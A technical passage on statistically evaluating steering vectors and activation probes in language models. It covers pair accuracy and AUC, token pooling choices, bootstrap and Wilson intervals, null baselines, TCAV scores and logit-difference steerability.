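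Another common choice is to divide the mean margin by the spread of the projections within each class, which gives Cohen's d. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports it for responses written under an aligned and a malicious system prompt. Cohen's d doesn't take into account which positive is paired with which negative, so differences between questions count as noise. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio divides |v|² by the total variance of the positive and negative activations, including even the variance perpendicular to v, which can't affect any margin.

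### Pair accuracy, AUC and threshold accuracy

Suppose the positive texts in three pairs have projections of 1.2, 5.2 and 9.2, and their negative partners have 1.0, 5.0 and 9.0. Every margin is 0.2, so the pair accuracy is 100%. But the positive is higher in only six of the nine possible positive-negative comparisons, so the AUC (also written AUROC) is 0.67. No threshold classifies more than four of the six texts correctly. With 100 pairs spaced in the same way, the pair accuracy would still be 100%, but the AUC would be 0.505.

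The measures differ because pairing cancels whatever the question contributes to both projections. AUC is what pair accuracy would be, on average, if each positive were matched with a random negative. For normal projections with equal spread in the two classes, the relationship depends on r, the correlation between the projections of the two members of a pair:

AUC = Φ(d / √2), pair accuracy = Φ(d / √(2(1 − r)))

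where d is now Cohen's d. If d is 0.5, the AUC is 0.64 whatever r is. The pair accuracy is also 0.64 when r is 0, but it rises to 0.69 when r is 0.5 and to 0.87 when r is 0.9. Closely matched prompts have a high r, so the better the pairs, the more pair accuracy exceeds AUC.

Which number matters depends on what the direction is for:

| Use of the direction | Number to report |
|---|---|
| Checking that it follows the behaviour when the question stays the same | Pair accuracy and signed margins |
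| Choosing between two answers to one question | Pair accuracy |
| Ranking a mixed collection, for example to pick texts for human review | AUC |
| Flagging single texts as they arrive | Detection and false-alarm rates at a threshold chosen beforehand |
| Steering | Signed change in the model's answers |

A monitor scores single texts without a negative partner for comparison, so high pair accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will work. In the example above, it would often miss texts or raise false alarms, even though the direction orders every pair correctly.

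The monitor's threshold is one more setting to choose on the selection set. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) tested directions that detect environmental, social and governance topics in financial texts. They fitted the threshold on 500 validation sentences and applied it unchanged to 500 test sentences. Choosing it on the test sentences would have raised accuracy by 0.013 on average and by 0.038 at most. It would have changed F1 by 0.021 on average and by 0.252 at most. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that are flagged.

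Test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives also make a monitor look more reliable than it is when positives are rare. A monitor that flags 90% of positive texts and 5% of negative ones is right 92.5% of the time on such a set. But if only 1% of real texts are positive, only about 15% of the texts it flags will be positive. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding 3,600 negative texts per concept, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. The ranking of the methods changed little, but directions from principal components performed substantially worse.

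When the positive and negative texts are unmatched, a high AUC may come largely from vocabulary, topic or style. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts, while most negatives were the studied model's answers to other instructions. The mean difference detected the concepts with an average AUC of 0.942, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, even though the test included texts that used a related word in a different sense. Matched pairs remove many of the differences in vocabulary, topic and style.

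### Which token to read

A text has one projection per token, so every measure above depends on how these become a single score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists the usual options. The differences between them show up in an invented pair of answers to the myopia question, with the projection of each token:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
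| Positive answer | Take | the | ten | dollars | now | . |
| Projection | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Negative answer | Wait | for | the | hundred | dollars | . |
| Projection | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The direction mostly follows impatience, but it also responds to large numbers, so "hundred" has the highest projection in both answers. Here p_t is the projection of token t, and T is the number of tokens.

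| Reading | Score of a text | Positive | Negative | Signed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | p_T | 1.80 | 0.30 | +1.50 |
| Mean | average of all p_t | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Highest rolling mean | largest average over three neighbouring tokens | 1.23 | 1.20 | +0.03 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | average of all p_t with weights proportional to exp(p_t) | 1.19 | 2.24 | −1.05 |
| Peak | largest p_t | 1.80 | 2.90 | −1.10 |

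Scoring at the last token ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, while scoring by the peak ranks it wrongly. The softmax-weighted mean also fails, because it gives more weight to tokens with high projections.

Reading the activation at the last token suits behaviours that belong to the text as a whole, because only that activation can carry information about all of it. The last token should be the same in both members of a pair, here a full stop, or the margin will partly reflect the final word. In multiple-choice pairs, the last token can instead be the answer letter, as in Braun's experiments. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reads the activation just before the model produces its answer, so the two prompts must differ earlier, for example in their instructions, or their activations will be identical.

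The mean is better when the evidence is spread over many tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that each position compresses what came before it, so pooling can recover information that no single position keeps. For a fixed direction, averaging the projections gives the same result as projecting the average activation, but the separate projections also show which tokens contributed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses them to draw heatmaps. It also trains an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. The probe's extra parameters can overfit, and the paper steers with only its classification weights, so the steering doesn't test the learned token weights.

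The token position, like the layer, is chosen on the selection set. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers compute a candidate vector at every layer and token position, then choose one by hand or with a statistic. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* compares last-token and mean reading at each layer and treats the comparison as part of model selection. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before any test.

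### How the peak goes wrong

Reporting peak activation only for positive texts leaves out the comparison with negative texts. A myopia direction may peak at 8 on both an impatient answer and the patient one, because both contain the same unusual token. The start-of-input marker, for example, often has a far larger activation than ordinary words.

Subtracting the negative member's peak restores the comparison between the two members, but it doesn't always help. In Braun's myopia pairs, the two inputs and their activations are identical up to the answer letter. If both members' highest projections fall in the question, their peaks are equal and the pair is a tie, however well the direction separates the answers.

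The peak also grows with the length of the text. The expected maximum of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87, and for 200 draws it is 2.75. If positive answers have 200 tokens and negative ones 20, the largest of the 220 draws is equally likely to fall on any token, so a meaningless direction will have a higher peak on the positive answer in 200 of 220 cases, or 91%. Even 60 tokens against 40 would give a pair accuracy of 60%. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent in practice, which changes the size of the effect but doesn't remove it. The mean doesn't have this bias, though it is noisier for short texts.

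Sadeghi and Becker compared the readings in three models, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA and positive and negative restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. They computed directions from last-token activations for the last-token and peak readings, and from averaged activations for the mean reading. They chose the best direction for each reading on one held-out set and measured its AUC on another.

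| Concept | Model | AUC, last token | Change with peak | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

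The peak was significantly worse in all six cases. Shared questions and start markers can't explain this, because Sadeghi and Becker took the maximum only over the answer or the review and excluded special tokens. The mean was significantly worse in two cases, both for truthfulness. The mean's small gains for sentiment weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they fit the idea that a review expresses sentiment throughout.

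Sadeghi and Becker point out that the comparison is unfair to peak activation in one respect, because the direction was computed from last tokens, and activations in the middle of a text have different averages and a different spread. The experiment shows that a direction computed at the last token shouldn't be used to score every token. They didn't test a direction computed from all tokens, which might do better with peak activation.

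In AxBench the directions do come from all tokens. Wu and colleagues give a practical reason for taking the maximum: their labels apply to whole texts but their methods score tokens, so they have to combine the scores. The maximum also suits their concepts, which they describe as often skewed towards single tokens. These concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features (the directions that such a network learns). It's unclear how much the maximum affected the published results, because they report taking the maximum in the method section but the mean in the results section.

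Hazenoot and colleagues' most accurate probe for environmental content used the last token, but their best probes for social and governance content used max pooling. Their max pooling differs from peak activation because they took the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens and trained the probe on the resulting vector, so the probe could adapt to the pooling. Each of these probes was also the best of 12 combinations of model and pooling, so small differences between combinations may be luck.

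### When the concept sits at one unknown token

Peak activation is the right measure when a single word or line determines whether the concept is present and its position is unknown, as with a password somewhere in a long document. Suppose the concept adds 5 to the projection of one token in 1,000, and all projections otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The mean rises by only 0.005, so comparing means gives a pair accuracy of about 54%. Comparing peaks gives about 97%, because the highest projection among 1,000 ordinary tokens is typically around 3.2.

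*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a maximum to keep a short harmful passage from being diluted by a long harmless context. An attention probe with softmax weights raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so the paper replaced the weighted average with the single highest-scoring token for each of the probe's heads. It also tested the highest rolling mean, which a single outlying token affects less.

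Peak activation can cause false alarms on long inputs if the threshold stays the same. If one in 10,000 harmless tokens exceeds the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless text of 200 tokens triggers an alarm 2% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens 63% of the time. The threshold therefore has to be set using texts as long as those the monitor will process.

To keep a signed contrast with the peak, one can build each pair from a single text by replacing only the passage that contains the concept with a harmless one of the same length. The margin is then the difference between the two peaks:

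m_j = max_t p(a_t⁺) − max_t p(a_t⁻)

Both maxima should leave out special tokens and the text before the replaced passage, because that text is identical in both members of the pair. An exact tie counts as half a correct pair. Whoever made the pair knows where the replaced passage is, so they can also count how often the positive member's peak falls inside it. If the margins are positive but the peaks fall elsewhere, the direction may be responding to a later side effect of the replacement.

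### What top-activating examples leave out

Researchers also use peak activation more informally to name directions. They collect the texts with the highest projections on a direction, read them and name the direction after what they have in common. Almost any direction can produce a list with a theme, so a list of ten texts about instant rewards is not strong evidence for a myopia direction.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this for BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took the ten sentences with the highest projections on each of 25 neurons (single coordinates of the activation) and 33 random directions. They also made 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found one for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the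 random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, only one did.

The theme also depended on the collection of texts. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels were about people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest ones in any direction tend to resemble one another, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. They studied sentence-level activations in the final layer of BERT, an old model, but a steering vector computed from one kind of prompt could easily produce the same illusion. The simplest control is to also give annotators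 lists of the top sentences for random directions.

Even when a direction has a real meaning, its top examples can make that meaning look narrower than it is. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose highest activations were about nuclear weapons, while its lower ones were about international conflict in general. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) measured this loss of coverage using a model trained to write texts that strongly activate a given direction. Descriptions based on those texts fitted only 38% of the real passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on passages from a corpus.

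Reading examples from the whole range of projections gives a fairer picture. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) labelled neurons in image networks over several ranges of activation and found no reason in the label quality to ignore the lower ranges. In some ranges, however, most neurons had nearly the same labels, usually colours and backgrounds, so not every activation is informative.

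The choice of negative examples matters too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that random texts without the feature are too varied to test a description well. If a feature responds to a word only in certain contexts, random negatives will rarely contain that word, so they can't distinguish the feature from one that responds to the word everywhere. The paper suggests taking counterexamples from features with similar directions. For a steering vector, the negative member of a well-matched pair already serves as such a counterexample, because it contains the same question and most of the same words as the positive member.

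## Bootstrap intervals and comparison with chance

A direction that orders 8 of 10 held-out pairs correctly has 80% accuracy, but ten pairs are too few to show that it beats chance. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from 49% to 94%, which includes the chance level of 50%. A direction unrelated to the behaviour would get 8 or more pairs right with a probability of 0.055.

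Margins and cosines need an interval and a comparison with chance, just as accuracies do. Simple formulas give both for accuracies. Researchers can use the bootstrap for margins, recomputing the statistic on many resamples of the data. The ordinary bootstrap is unsuitable for cosines because it makes pure noise look like agreement.

### Intervals for a small number of pairs

The probability of 0.055 comes from the sign test. If every margin is equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of correct pairs behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses:

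P(X ≥ 8) = (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.055

This test is one-sided, which is appropriate when the fitting pairs already determine the direction's sign. If an accuracy far below one half would also count as a finding, the test should be two-sided, which doubles the probability to 0.11.

For k correct pairs out of n, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

( k + z²/2 ± z √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ) / ( n + z² )

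Its midpoint is the accuracy after adding about four pairs, two right and two wrong, which pulls the interval toward one half. The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 8 out of 10 it runs from 0.55 to 1.05, so it includes impossible accuracies above 1 and excludes chance, which is one half.

| Correct pairs | 95% Wilson interval | One-sided sign test |
|---|---|---|
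| 8 of 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.055 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.006 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.00001 |

The Wald interval and the ordinary bootstrap are least reliable when accuracy is high. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts and counted how often each type of 95% interval contained the true value. With fewer than 50 texts and a high true proportion, the Wald interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The bootstrap was similarly erratic, while Wilson intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

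Both methods fail when all ten pairs are correct, because every resample is then also 100% correct and the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point. A direction with a true accuracy of 0.95 gets ten out of ten in 60% of tests, and each time the interval excludes the true value. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes this problem and cites the exact Clopper–Pearson bound for such cases. When all n pairs are correct, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.69 for ten pairs. The Wilson lower limit for ten pairs is 0.72.

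Advice on confidence intervals for language-model evaluations differs mainly because researchers have different sample sizes in mind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the normal distribution and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested normal and bootstrap intervals on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions and found them too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals that treat every accuracy as equally likely before seeing the data. For 8 correct answers out of 10, the Bayesian interval is 0.48 to 0.94, almost the same as Wilson's. Most steering studies have tens of test pairs, so Bowyer and colleagues'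 advice fits them better.

How many pairs to set aside also depends on the precision required. According to Anglin's tables, estimating an accuracy of 0.80 to within 0.10 takes 61 independent cases, and to within 0.05 it takes 245. Detecting that a direction is better than chance takes fewer cases. If the true accuracy is 0.75, a one-sided sign test at the 5% level detects this about 24% of the time with 10 pairs and 97% of the time with 50.

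### Bootstrapping the mean signed margin

Wilson intervals apply only to proportions. The bootstrap also works for the mean signed margin, the median margin and other summaries. For n test pairs and a fixed direction:

1. Draw n pairs at random with replacement, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean of their signed margins.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
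4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Suppose the ten margins behind the 8 out of 10 are 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.3. Their mean is 0.8, with a bootstrap interval of about 0.2 to 1.4. The usual t interval is 0.1 to 1.5. The bootstrap interval is narrower because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only ten values. If the margins are roughly normal, it is about 18% too narrow with 10 pairs and 3% with 50. The t interval is therefore safer for a plain mean of few margins.

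Both intervals show how one particular vector's mean margin might change with other test pairs. This is the relevant uncertainty if that vector will be used, but it doesn't include how well a vector from another fitting set would do.

To include that second source of uncertainty, one can resample the fitting pairs as well, recompute the direction each time and score it on held-out test pairs. Without a separate test set, one can score each recomputed direction on the pairs its resample left out. With 60 pairs, a resample contains about 38 different ones and leaves out the other 22. Scoring the direction on all 60 would bring back the overfitting described earlier, because most of them were used to compute it.

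The refitted directions are noisier than the original because repeated pairs add no information. The mean of a resample of n pairs is about as noisy as the mean of n/2 independent pairs. In the earlier noise model, with 4,096 dimensions and a shared vector of length 2σ, the direction from 50 pairs orders 67% of new pairs correctly, while directions refitted on resamples order about 62% correctly. The score on left-out pairs therefore tends to underestimate the original direction's accuracy. Its spread is also too wide to serve as an interval for that accuracy, because each resample leaves out so few pairs to score.

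If the procedure includes choosing a layer, each resample has to repeat that choice. A resample can contain several copies of the same pair, and cross-validation has to keep them all in the same fold. Otherwise, a vector can be scored on a pair that was also used to fit it.

### What to resample

The bootstrap should resample whatever unit one would collect more of to repeat the study. For matched prompts this is the whole pair, since drawing positives and negatives separately would destroy the matching. The token is never the right unit. Fifty pairs of 200-token texts contain 10,000 tokens per class, and treating these as independent could make the interval 14 times too narrow.

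When several pairs share a question, the bootstrap resamples whole questions, keeping each question's pairs together. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, grouping by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, grouping by problem raised it by a factor of 1.9. MGSM has the same maths problems in several languages, and these translations resemble paraphrases of a steering question. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

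The loss of information depends on how strongly the results within a group are correlated. With B pairs per question and a correlation of c between their results, the effective number of independent pairs is

n_eff = n / (1 + c(B − 1))

One hundred pairs made from 20 questions, with five paraphrases each and c = 0.5, count as about 33 independent pairs. If 80 of the 100 are correct, this adjustment widens the Wilson interval from 0.71–0.87 to 0.64–0.90. Anglin also recommends a correction for estimating the variation between questions from only 20 questions, which widens the interval slightly more, to 0.62–0.91.

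Resampling at too low a level can produce intervals that usually miss the true value. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated evaluations of AI agents that operate a computer. When it resampled only the repeated attempts at each task, nominal 95% intervals contained the true overall score 17% of the time.

A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the questions first and then the pairs within each question drawn. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, its intervals covered the true value 94.7% of the time, compared with 91.7% when only the people were resampled and each person's texts were kept together. Both versions included one artificial success and one artificial failure to keep the intervals from collapsing. With only about three texts per person, resampling only the people was accurate enough, and the hierarchical intervals were too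 wide. Steering datasets with a few paraphrases per question are closer to this case.

If the result is supposed to hold for new templates, the bootstrap needs to resample templates as well as questions. Resampling only the questions shows how much the result would vary with new questions in the same templates. Four templates give only 35 different resamples, too few for a trustworthy interval, so reporting the result for each template is better.

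### Why the bootstrap misleads for directions

Researchers often test whether a steering vector is stable by resampling the pairs, recomputing the vector and reporting its cosine with the original, but pure noise also gives high cosines. The derivations in this part do not come from the cited papers.

Let c_i be the number of times pair i appears in a resample. The resampled mean is v* = Σ c_i δ_i / n, and the counts add up to n. If the differences are noise in thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular. With length 1 each,

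v · v* = Σ c_i / n² = 1/n

|v|² = 1/n

|v*|² = Σ c_i² / n² ≈ 2/n

The last line holds because c_i² averages about 2. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cos(v, v*) ≈ (1/n) / √(2/n²) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The value doesn't depend on n, so adding pairs won't reveal the problem. With 50 pairs of noise, a 95% bootstrap interval for this cosine runs from about 0.65 to 0.79. The interval is narrow and far above zero, even though another 50 pairs would give an unrelated vector.

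If the differences do agree, with an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the same calculation gives

cos(v, v*) ≈ √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (2 + (n − 2)ρ) )

The table compares this with what new data would show, for 50 pairs.

| Average pairwise cosine (ρ) | Resampled mean with original mean | Two resampled means | Means of two separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
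| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

A vector with a reported bootstrap stability of 0.82 could therefore have a cosine of only 0.51 with the vector computed from new pairs.

Repeated pairs also inflate the average pairwise cosine. Two draws in a resample are the same pair with probability 1/n, and a pair has a cosine of 1 with itself. The expected average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

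so the resamples overstate agreement by (1 − ρ)/n. With 20 pairs and a ρ of 0.05, the resamples average 0.10. With 50 pairs of noise, the bootstrap interval is about 0.01 to 0.03, which excludes the true value of zero. Leave-one-out cosines suffer as well, because removing one copy of a pair leaves the others in the mean.

There are three ways to avoid this:

- **Disjoint halves.** The split-half cosine from the section on leave-one-out cosine has an expected value of zero for noise.
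- **Subsampling without replacement.** Draw half the pairs many times, with no repeats, and compute the average pairwise cosine of each half. For statistics that behave like averages, the spread across such halves is about right for the full dataset without rescaling. But the cosine between a half-sample's vector and the full vector is still 0.71 for noise, since the full set contains the half.
- **Leaving out self-matches.** Resample with replacement but skip every comparison of a pair with itself. If U* is the sum of the resampled differences after scaling each to length 1, the corrected average is (|U*|² − Σc_i²) / (n² − Σc_i²).

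The problem affects only statistics that compare pairs with each other or with a mean that includes them. Bootstrapping the cosines between test pairs and a fixed direction is as safe as bootstrapping the pairs' margins.

### What chance looks like

An interval shows how precise a result is. To judge whether the result is surprising, we need to compare it with the values that the same procedure gives when the labels or the direction carry no information.

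The sign-flip null removes the information in the labels. It swaps the positive and negative members of each pair at random, which multiplies each δ_i by +1 or −1, then repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer and token position. A pair gets the same flip at every layer, and pairs that share a question are best flipped together. If b of B random runs do at least as well as the original one, the p-value is

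p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Comparing a statistic with its values in the flipped runs works even when overfitting inflates it, because overfitting inflates those values too. For example, a full-mean cosine of 0.16 from 50 pairs is only slightly above chance if the flipped runs average 0.14.

If the direction is already fixed, flipping the signs of the test margins is enough to compare their mean with chance. The ten margins above have 1,024 sign patterns, of which 22 give a mean of 0.8 or more, so p is 0.021. The sign test gave 0.055 for the same pairs. The sign-flip test gives a lower p-value here because the two negative margins are smaller in magnitude, on average, than the positive ones. It also needs a stronger assumption, that without an effect a margin of +2 would be as likely as one of −2.

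Random directions are a harder baseline to beat than the usual 50%. Their average accuracy is 50%, but a single random direction can be far from it. Suppose the differences have an average pairwise cosine of ρ and isotropic noise. The vector they share has a small projection on any random direction, which shifts all the margins the same way. By a short calculation, not taken from the papers cited, the ratio of the mean margin to the margins' standard deviation varies between random directions with mean 0 and variance ρ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.2, 95% of random directions have a true accuracy between 16% and 84%. With ρ = 0.05, the range is 33% to 67%.

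A vector that orders 75% of 200 test pairs correctly would pass any sign test, but at ρ = 0.2 it would not stand out among random directions, because positives and negatives also differ along many other directions. If the fitting pairs determine which end of each random direction counts as positive, as they do for a principal component, the average accuracy at ρ = 0.2 rises to about 65%, which is then the fair baseline. Real noise isn't isotropic, so the range for random directions has to be estimated from the data, for example by scoring 1,000 of them on the same test pairs. For unnormalised dot products, they should have the same length as v. Length doesn't affect accuracies, cosines or signed margins as defined here.

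A third baseline keeps the method but replaces the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vectors described earlier and a test called TCAV. For the concept of stripes and the class "zebra", the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step along the stripes vector raises the model's score for "zebra".

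Kim and colleagues recognized early that a random set of images also yields a vector. They therefore trained each vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random images, and used a t-test to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5. They also halved the significance threshold to allow for two tests. This procedure has two weaknesses. With 500 runs, even a mean score of 0.51 can be statistically significant, and a meaningless direction need not score 0.5, for the same reason that random directions need not order half the pairs correctly. Scores from many random concepts would show how far from 0.5 meaningless vectors fall.

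A random concept for steering vectors is the difference in mean activations between two groups of prompts drawn at random from one pool. It uses the same number of pairs, layer and token position as the original steering vector. It points along axes on which activations vary a lot, unlike a vector of random numbers.

| Baseline | What changes | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip null | Labels within pairs | Positives and negatives differ systematically |
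| Random directions | The vector | They differ more along v than along most directions |
| Random concepts | The prompts used for fitting | Ordinary variation between prompts doesn't produce a vector this good |

A constant answer letter would beat all three, so none of them replaces balancing the letter across pairs.

### Stable directions with unstable scores

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score, which counts signs, often stopped falling while the vector kept improving. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) analysed why in *α-TCAV*.

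For a single image, let s be the true effect of a small step along the concept direction. A vector computed from N examples gives a noisy estimate of s with a standard deviation of τ/√N. TCAV counts the image as positive if the estimate is above zero, which happens with probability

Φ(√N s / τ)

The probability that the estimate is positive approaches 1 as N grows if s is positive. If s is zero, that probability is one half for every N, even though the estimate itself gets closer to zero.

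Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth score, Φ(α × estimate), where α controls how sharply the score switches from 0 to 1. Clear effects still score near 0 or 1, but an estimate near zero scores about one half. With α = √N/τ, the score equals the probability that s is positive, assuming all values of s were equally likely beforehand.

The two papers give conflicting advice on how to use a fixed number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting them into several sets and averaging the TCAV scores, though they prefer one large set when the aim is a stable vector. Schnoor and colleagues recommend computing one vector from all the examples and using the smooth score. By their formulas, if √N s/τ is 2, one vector gets the sign right 98% of the time, while each of five vectors from smaller sets does so 81% of the time. Averaging the five pulls the score toward one half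 and raises its variance slightly, from 0.022 to 0.030. Averaging helps much only when the effect is near zero, and it cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.05 when s is exactly zero.

In an experiment with bird photographs, Schnoor and colleagues drew 250 sets of examples at each of three set sizes N, from 40 to 400. The variance of the vector fell roughly as 1/N, and the variance of the score for a whole class of birds generally fell more slowly. This is still better than the theory predicts for a single neutral image, because a class mixes borderline images with clear ones. More data didn't correct a biased vector, though. Vectors from pooled examples partly reflected the species in which an attribute was common, and this bias became easier to see as sampling noise fell.

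Held-out pair accuracy also counts signs, so test pairs with a true margin near zero make it unstable in the same way. To find such pairs, one can refit the vector on resampled fitting pairs, keep the test pairs fixed, and compute the standard deviation t_j of each test pair's margin m_j. Replacing the count of correct pairs with the average of Φ(m_j / t_j) adapts the smooth score to steering vectors. With ten test pairs, an accuracy of 80% is much more reproducible if all eight correct pairs have margins above 2t_j than if four of them are within one t_j of zero.

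### Comparing two directions

Researchers often want to know whether one direction, such as a mean difference, beats another, such as a probe. If they score both directions on the same test pairs, they can test the differences between the scores directly. Overlapping intervals for the two directions don't settle the question.

If the scores for the two directions have equal variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their paired difference is 1 − r times that of an unpaired one, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formulas in the paper give one half.) To bootstrap the difference, one draws test pairs, computes both scores on the same draw and subtracts. Drawing separately for each direction would lose this reduction in variance.

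Only the pairs that two directions order differently are informative about which direction is more accurate. Suppose direction A orders 42 of 50 pairs correctly and direction B orders 36 correctly. If A alone is right on seven pairs and B alone on one, a one-sided sign test on those eight pairs gives a p-value of 0.035. If A alone is right on twelve and B alone on six, the accuracies are the same but the p-value is 0.12. A report that gives only the two accuracies omits the counts needed for this test.

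Margins at a single layer can be compared in the same way. Their scale differs between layers, so cosines or counts of correct and incorrect results are safer for comparing layers. Bowyer and colleagues found that the ordinary paired intervals are also too narrow when there are very few pairs, and they recommend a Bayesian version that models the correlation.

A comparison between two directions is biased if the pairs used for it also helped to choose one of them. Sadeghi and Becker picked the best candidate from a family of directions on one held-out split, then compared it with the mean-difference direction on a second split. They decided in advance to require an improvement of at least 10% and a paired 95% bootstrap interval that excluded zero. The 10% minimum matters because even a trivial gain can be statistically significant when the test set is large.

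### Many layers and many concepts

Comparing the best score from a search over layers with the best score from each flipped run accounts for both the search and the correlation between layers.

Testing several concepts requires a further correction. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no true effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection with a little more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In a first screening, where a few false leads are acceptable, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

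These thresholds also require a minimum amount of data. Eight correct pairs out of eight have a sign-test probability of 0.0039, so no result with eight test pairs per concept could pass a threshold of 0.0025. Nine out of nine would pass, at 0.0020. A sign-flip test needs at least 399 random flips to reach 0.0025, and several thousand to estimate a p-value that small with any precision.

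## Testing the steering effect on held-out prompts

A vector that orders every held-out pair correctly may still fail to steer the model. To test steering, researchers run the model on new prompts with and without the vector and compare its answers. The average change is often in the intended direction, but the model can still move the opposite way on a large share of prompts.

### Logit difference and steerability

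The simplest test uses multiple-choice prompts that stop just before the answer letter. The logit difference on prompt i is

L_i = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

Suppose the impatient answer to a myopia question is "B", with a logit of 14.2, and "A" has a logit of 15.0. Then L is −0.8. If we consider only these two answers, the model gives the impatient one a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 0.31.

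The measures in this section come from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) by Tan, Chanin and colleagues, who prefer logit differences to probabilities because logits probably respond more linearly to a change in the activations. An average of probabilities would also mostly reflect the prompts on which the model was undecided, because raising the logit difference L by 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if L was 0, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 if L was −4. The measures ignore all tokens except "A" and "B", but this loses little because those two consistently had the highest logits.

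Write L_i(λ) for the logit difference when the vector is added with multiplier λ. The signed change under steering is

ΔL_i = L_i(1) − L_i(0)

and it is positive when the model moves toward the behaviour. Tan and colleagues use seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line to the mean logit difference at each. The slope of that line is the steerability. Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero, the formula is short:

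s = Σ λ L(λ) / Σ λ² = Σ λ L(λ) / 7

If the seven means are −2.0, −1.6, −1.1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, then s is 7.3/7, or 1.04. Each unit of the multiplier adds about one logit in favour of the behaviour.

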